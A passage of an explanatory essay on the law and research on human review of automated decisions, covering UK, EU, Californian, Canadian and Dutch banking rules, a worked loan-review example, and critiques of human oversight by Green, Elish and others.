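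UK organisations can now make most significant decisions automatically. They must tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. The regulator, quoted on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, describes the change as a move from prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

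The Act has a weaker test of human involvement for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An official who had that opportunity but approved everything unread would satisfy this test but probably fail the one for other organisations.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, explained the ordinary test in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A reviewer should assess the decision, take the relevant data into account, and have the training and authority to change the result. The reviewer should do this for every decision before it takes effect, and the organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did. Random spot checks may help find errors, but they do not turn automated decisions into human ones,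 because some decisions would go unchecked.

The ICO found that recruiters often failed the test without realising it. Most employers in its report *Meaningful human involvement* thought their software only supported decisions. In one case study, the software rated applicants green, amber or red. The manager concentrated on the green applicants and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classed those rejections as solely automated, although the manager had made each one personally. The same manager can therefore make both human and automated decisions, depending on which applications get real attention.

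This guidance is not yet final. The Information Commission replaced the ICO in September 2026 (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026), and its report *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still lists guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code is also in preparation, and Rijo (2026) reported in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the regulator was collecting evidence on AI agents for it.

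### California and Canada

California's privacy regulator finished its rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025, and businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. They apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output without human involvement.

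The rules define human involvement as requiring a reviewer to know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A business that does not meet this definition must notify people in advance, explain its use of the technology on request, and usually let them opt out. In many cases it can offer an appeal to a person instead.

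Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making limits automation in federal departments by type of case, according to how much harm a wrong decision could do. It covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. A department completes a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels, depending on how serious and lasting its effects could be. At levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, people must intervene at defined points, and a person must make the final decision.

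### Suspicious transactions at Dutch banks

Dutch banks keep people in charge of one kind of decision while automating others in the same process. They use software to look for signs of money laundering or terrorist financing in customers' transactions. In *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, the Dutch Banking Association explains that analysts review the resulting alerts. If an analyst cannot reasonably rule out a risk, the bank must file a report with the national Financial Intelligence Unit. (Dutch law calls these "unusual" activity reports until July 2027, when they become "suspicious" activity reports under new EU rules.)

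Analysts currently make every decision to file a report on a customer. But some models automatically close alerts that look like obvious false alarms, and bank staff check a random sample of those. The bank may therefore miss a money launderer because no one looked at the case.

This division makes sense as protection for customers. Banks generally cannot tell customers about a report, because that could help criminals avoid detection, so an innocent customer has little chance to contest it. The customer can ask the data protection authority to check that the bank handled the data lawfully, but first has to suspect that something happened. The analyst may be the only person able to correct a mistake before the bank files the report.

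According to the Dutch Banking Association, transaction monitoring is not among the AI Act's high-risk uses, so Article 14 does not apply to it. From 10 July 2027, however, the new EU money-laundering regulation will require meaningful human intervention in automated decisions to refuse a customer, end the relationship or block a transaction. The association considers this stricter than a general duty of oversight.

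### A reviewer who approves 97% in seconds

Suppose a lender's software handles 1,000 loan applications a day and recommends refusing 200 of them. An employee accepts 970 of the recommendations, spending about four seconds on each case, and gets through the whole day's applications in just over an hour. The rules would probably treat this as follows:

| Rule | Likely result | Evidence of real review |
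|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Automated decisions, if a low score nearly always leads to refusal | Refusals reversed for reasons beyond the score |
| AI Act Article 14, from December 2027 | Not a breach by itself | Working override and stop controls, clear instructions, trained staff with enough support |
| UK law | Solely automated wherever the employee did not consider the case | A record of what the employee considered in each case, before the decision took effect |
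| California's rules | No human involvement if the employee did not analyse the output and other relevant information | Logs of the information opened, proof of training and authority |
| Canada's directive, for a similar government system | Allowed at levels I and II, doubtful at III and IV | An impact assessment, defined points of intervention, a log of overrides |

The 97% figure matters less than which recommendations the employee overrides. If all 30 overrides reverse refusals, 15% of the applicants the software recommended refusing get a loan. If all 30 turn approvals into refusals, every applicant with a low score is refused, as almost all were in the SCHUFA case. A lender should therefore report its override rate for refusals separately.

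A four-second review is stronger evidence that the employee was not checking properly than the approval rate is, since nobody can read a loan application that fast. But a longer review would not prove that the employee was checking properly, as the experiment on emissions figures showed. If a rule required written reasons, employees could also give the same stock sentence each time.

Planted errors would provide better evidence. The lender could add 50 fictitious applications with clearly wrong refusals and count how many the employee caught. If the employee caught 40, the lender could show that the review worked. If the employee caught only two, a training certificate and an override button would be little defence in practice. None of the rules in the table explicitly requires such a test.

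A proper review of all 1,000 applications at two minutes each would take about 33 hours of work a day. Reviewing only the 200 refusals would take less than seven hours. In the UK, the lender could review only the refusals and treat the approvals as automated decisions with the required safeguards. In the EU, the approvals would also have to fall under one of Article 22's exceptions.

The lender could instead automate everything and rely on people to contest wrong refusals. Suppose 20 of the 200 refusals are wrong. If one in ten of the wrongly refused applicants complains, the lender can correct only two mistakes. An employee who reviewed every refusal and caught half the errors would correct ten. The right to contest a decision is therefore a poor substitute for review unless many people use it.

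### Can people provide the oversight the law assumes?

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, thinks the whole approach is mistaken. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made without people, some emphasise officials' freedom to override the software, and some require the human role to be "meaningful". Green argues that all three depend on people judging when an algorithm is wrong and correcting it, which, according to the research, they mostly cannot do.

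Green also argues that such policies do harm by making a faulty tool seem acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and then answer criticism of the decision by pointing to the software. Green would require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public could then review the plan and reject it before the agency adopts the tool.

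The evidence for the first part is substantial but mixed. Most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm they overruled, but child-welfare staff partly compensated for faulty scores without being told they were faulty. "Cannot" is therefore too strong as a general claim, though it may be true of a particular tool and workplace. This uncertainty supports Green's remedy, because a test on the agency's own staff would settle the question for that tool and workplace. The second part is harder to test, because it requires knowing which tools an agency would have abandoned if it could not promise human oversight.

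The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some received advice from a system designed to be fair, and others from a generic system that discriminated. The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias in decisions, but the professionals' own prejudices still affected the results. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override.

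Discrimination can be invisible in a single case. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are equally qualified, and the software recommends 60 of the men and 40 of the women. A reviewer who sees one rejected woman has no obvious reason to object, because the software also rejected 40 equally qualified men. The pattern appears only when someone compares the results for men and women, so even a careful reviewer who meets every requirement of the UK guidance could miss it.

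Such a count requires data on sex, ethnicity or other characteristics, some of which privacy law protects strictly. Developers of high-risk systems could already use sensitive data to detect bias where strictly necessary, and the European Union's July 2026 amendment extended that permission to organisations that deploy such systems. For transaction monitoring, the Dutch Banking Association suggests checking whether each group's share of alerts matches its share of customers, and whether some groups have more false alarms than others.

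In reply to critics of human oversight, Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a person may be there not only to correct errors but also to explain a decision, preserve the dignity of those affected, slow the process down or take responsibility. They want lawmakers to specify which of these roles the person is meant to fill. An applicant may value a hearing from a person even if the decision stays the same, but an employee who approves a refusal in four seconds hasn't heard the applicant or corrected any errors.

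Another reply, from Laux in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, is to assume that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives and to design oversight accordingly, for instance through group decisions, limited terms and outside scrutiny of the overseers. This is close to Green's position, since both would make institutions responsible for showing that oversight works.

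In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology and the company behind it, because the blame for a failure falls on the nearest person. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control panel light showed that the system had sent a signal to close a valve, and operators wrongly took it to mean that the valve had closed. Much of the early blame fell on them.

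A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows both the force and the limits of this argument. Uber had given one safety driver the job of watching a self-driving test car that rarely needed help. The car killed a pedestrian while the driver was looking at a phone. The driver had neglected a real duty and later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors did not charge Uber. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its failure to guard against complacency.

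EU law partly addresses Elish's concern by placing its main duties and fines on organisations. An employer can still discipline the reviewer, however, and a physician who approves a bad prescription may face a licensing board. Removing all personal responsibility could make reviewers less careful. A fairer rule would hold them responsible only for errors they had the time, information and authority to correct. Under that rule, the employee with four seconds per application could be blamed for not reporting the workload, but the lender would bear most of the blame for the wrong refusals.
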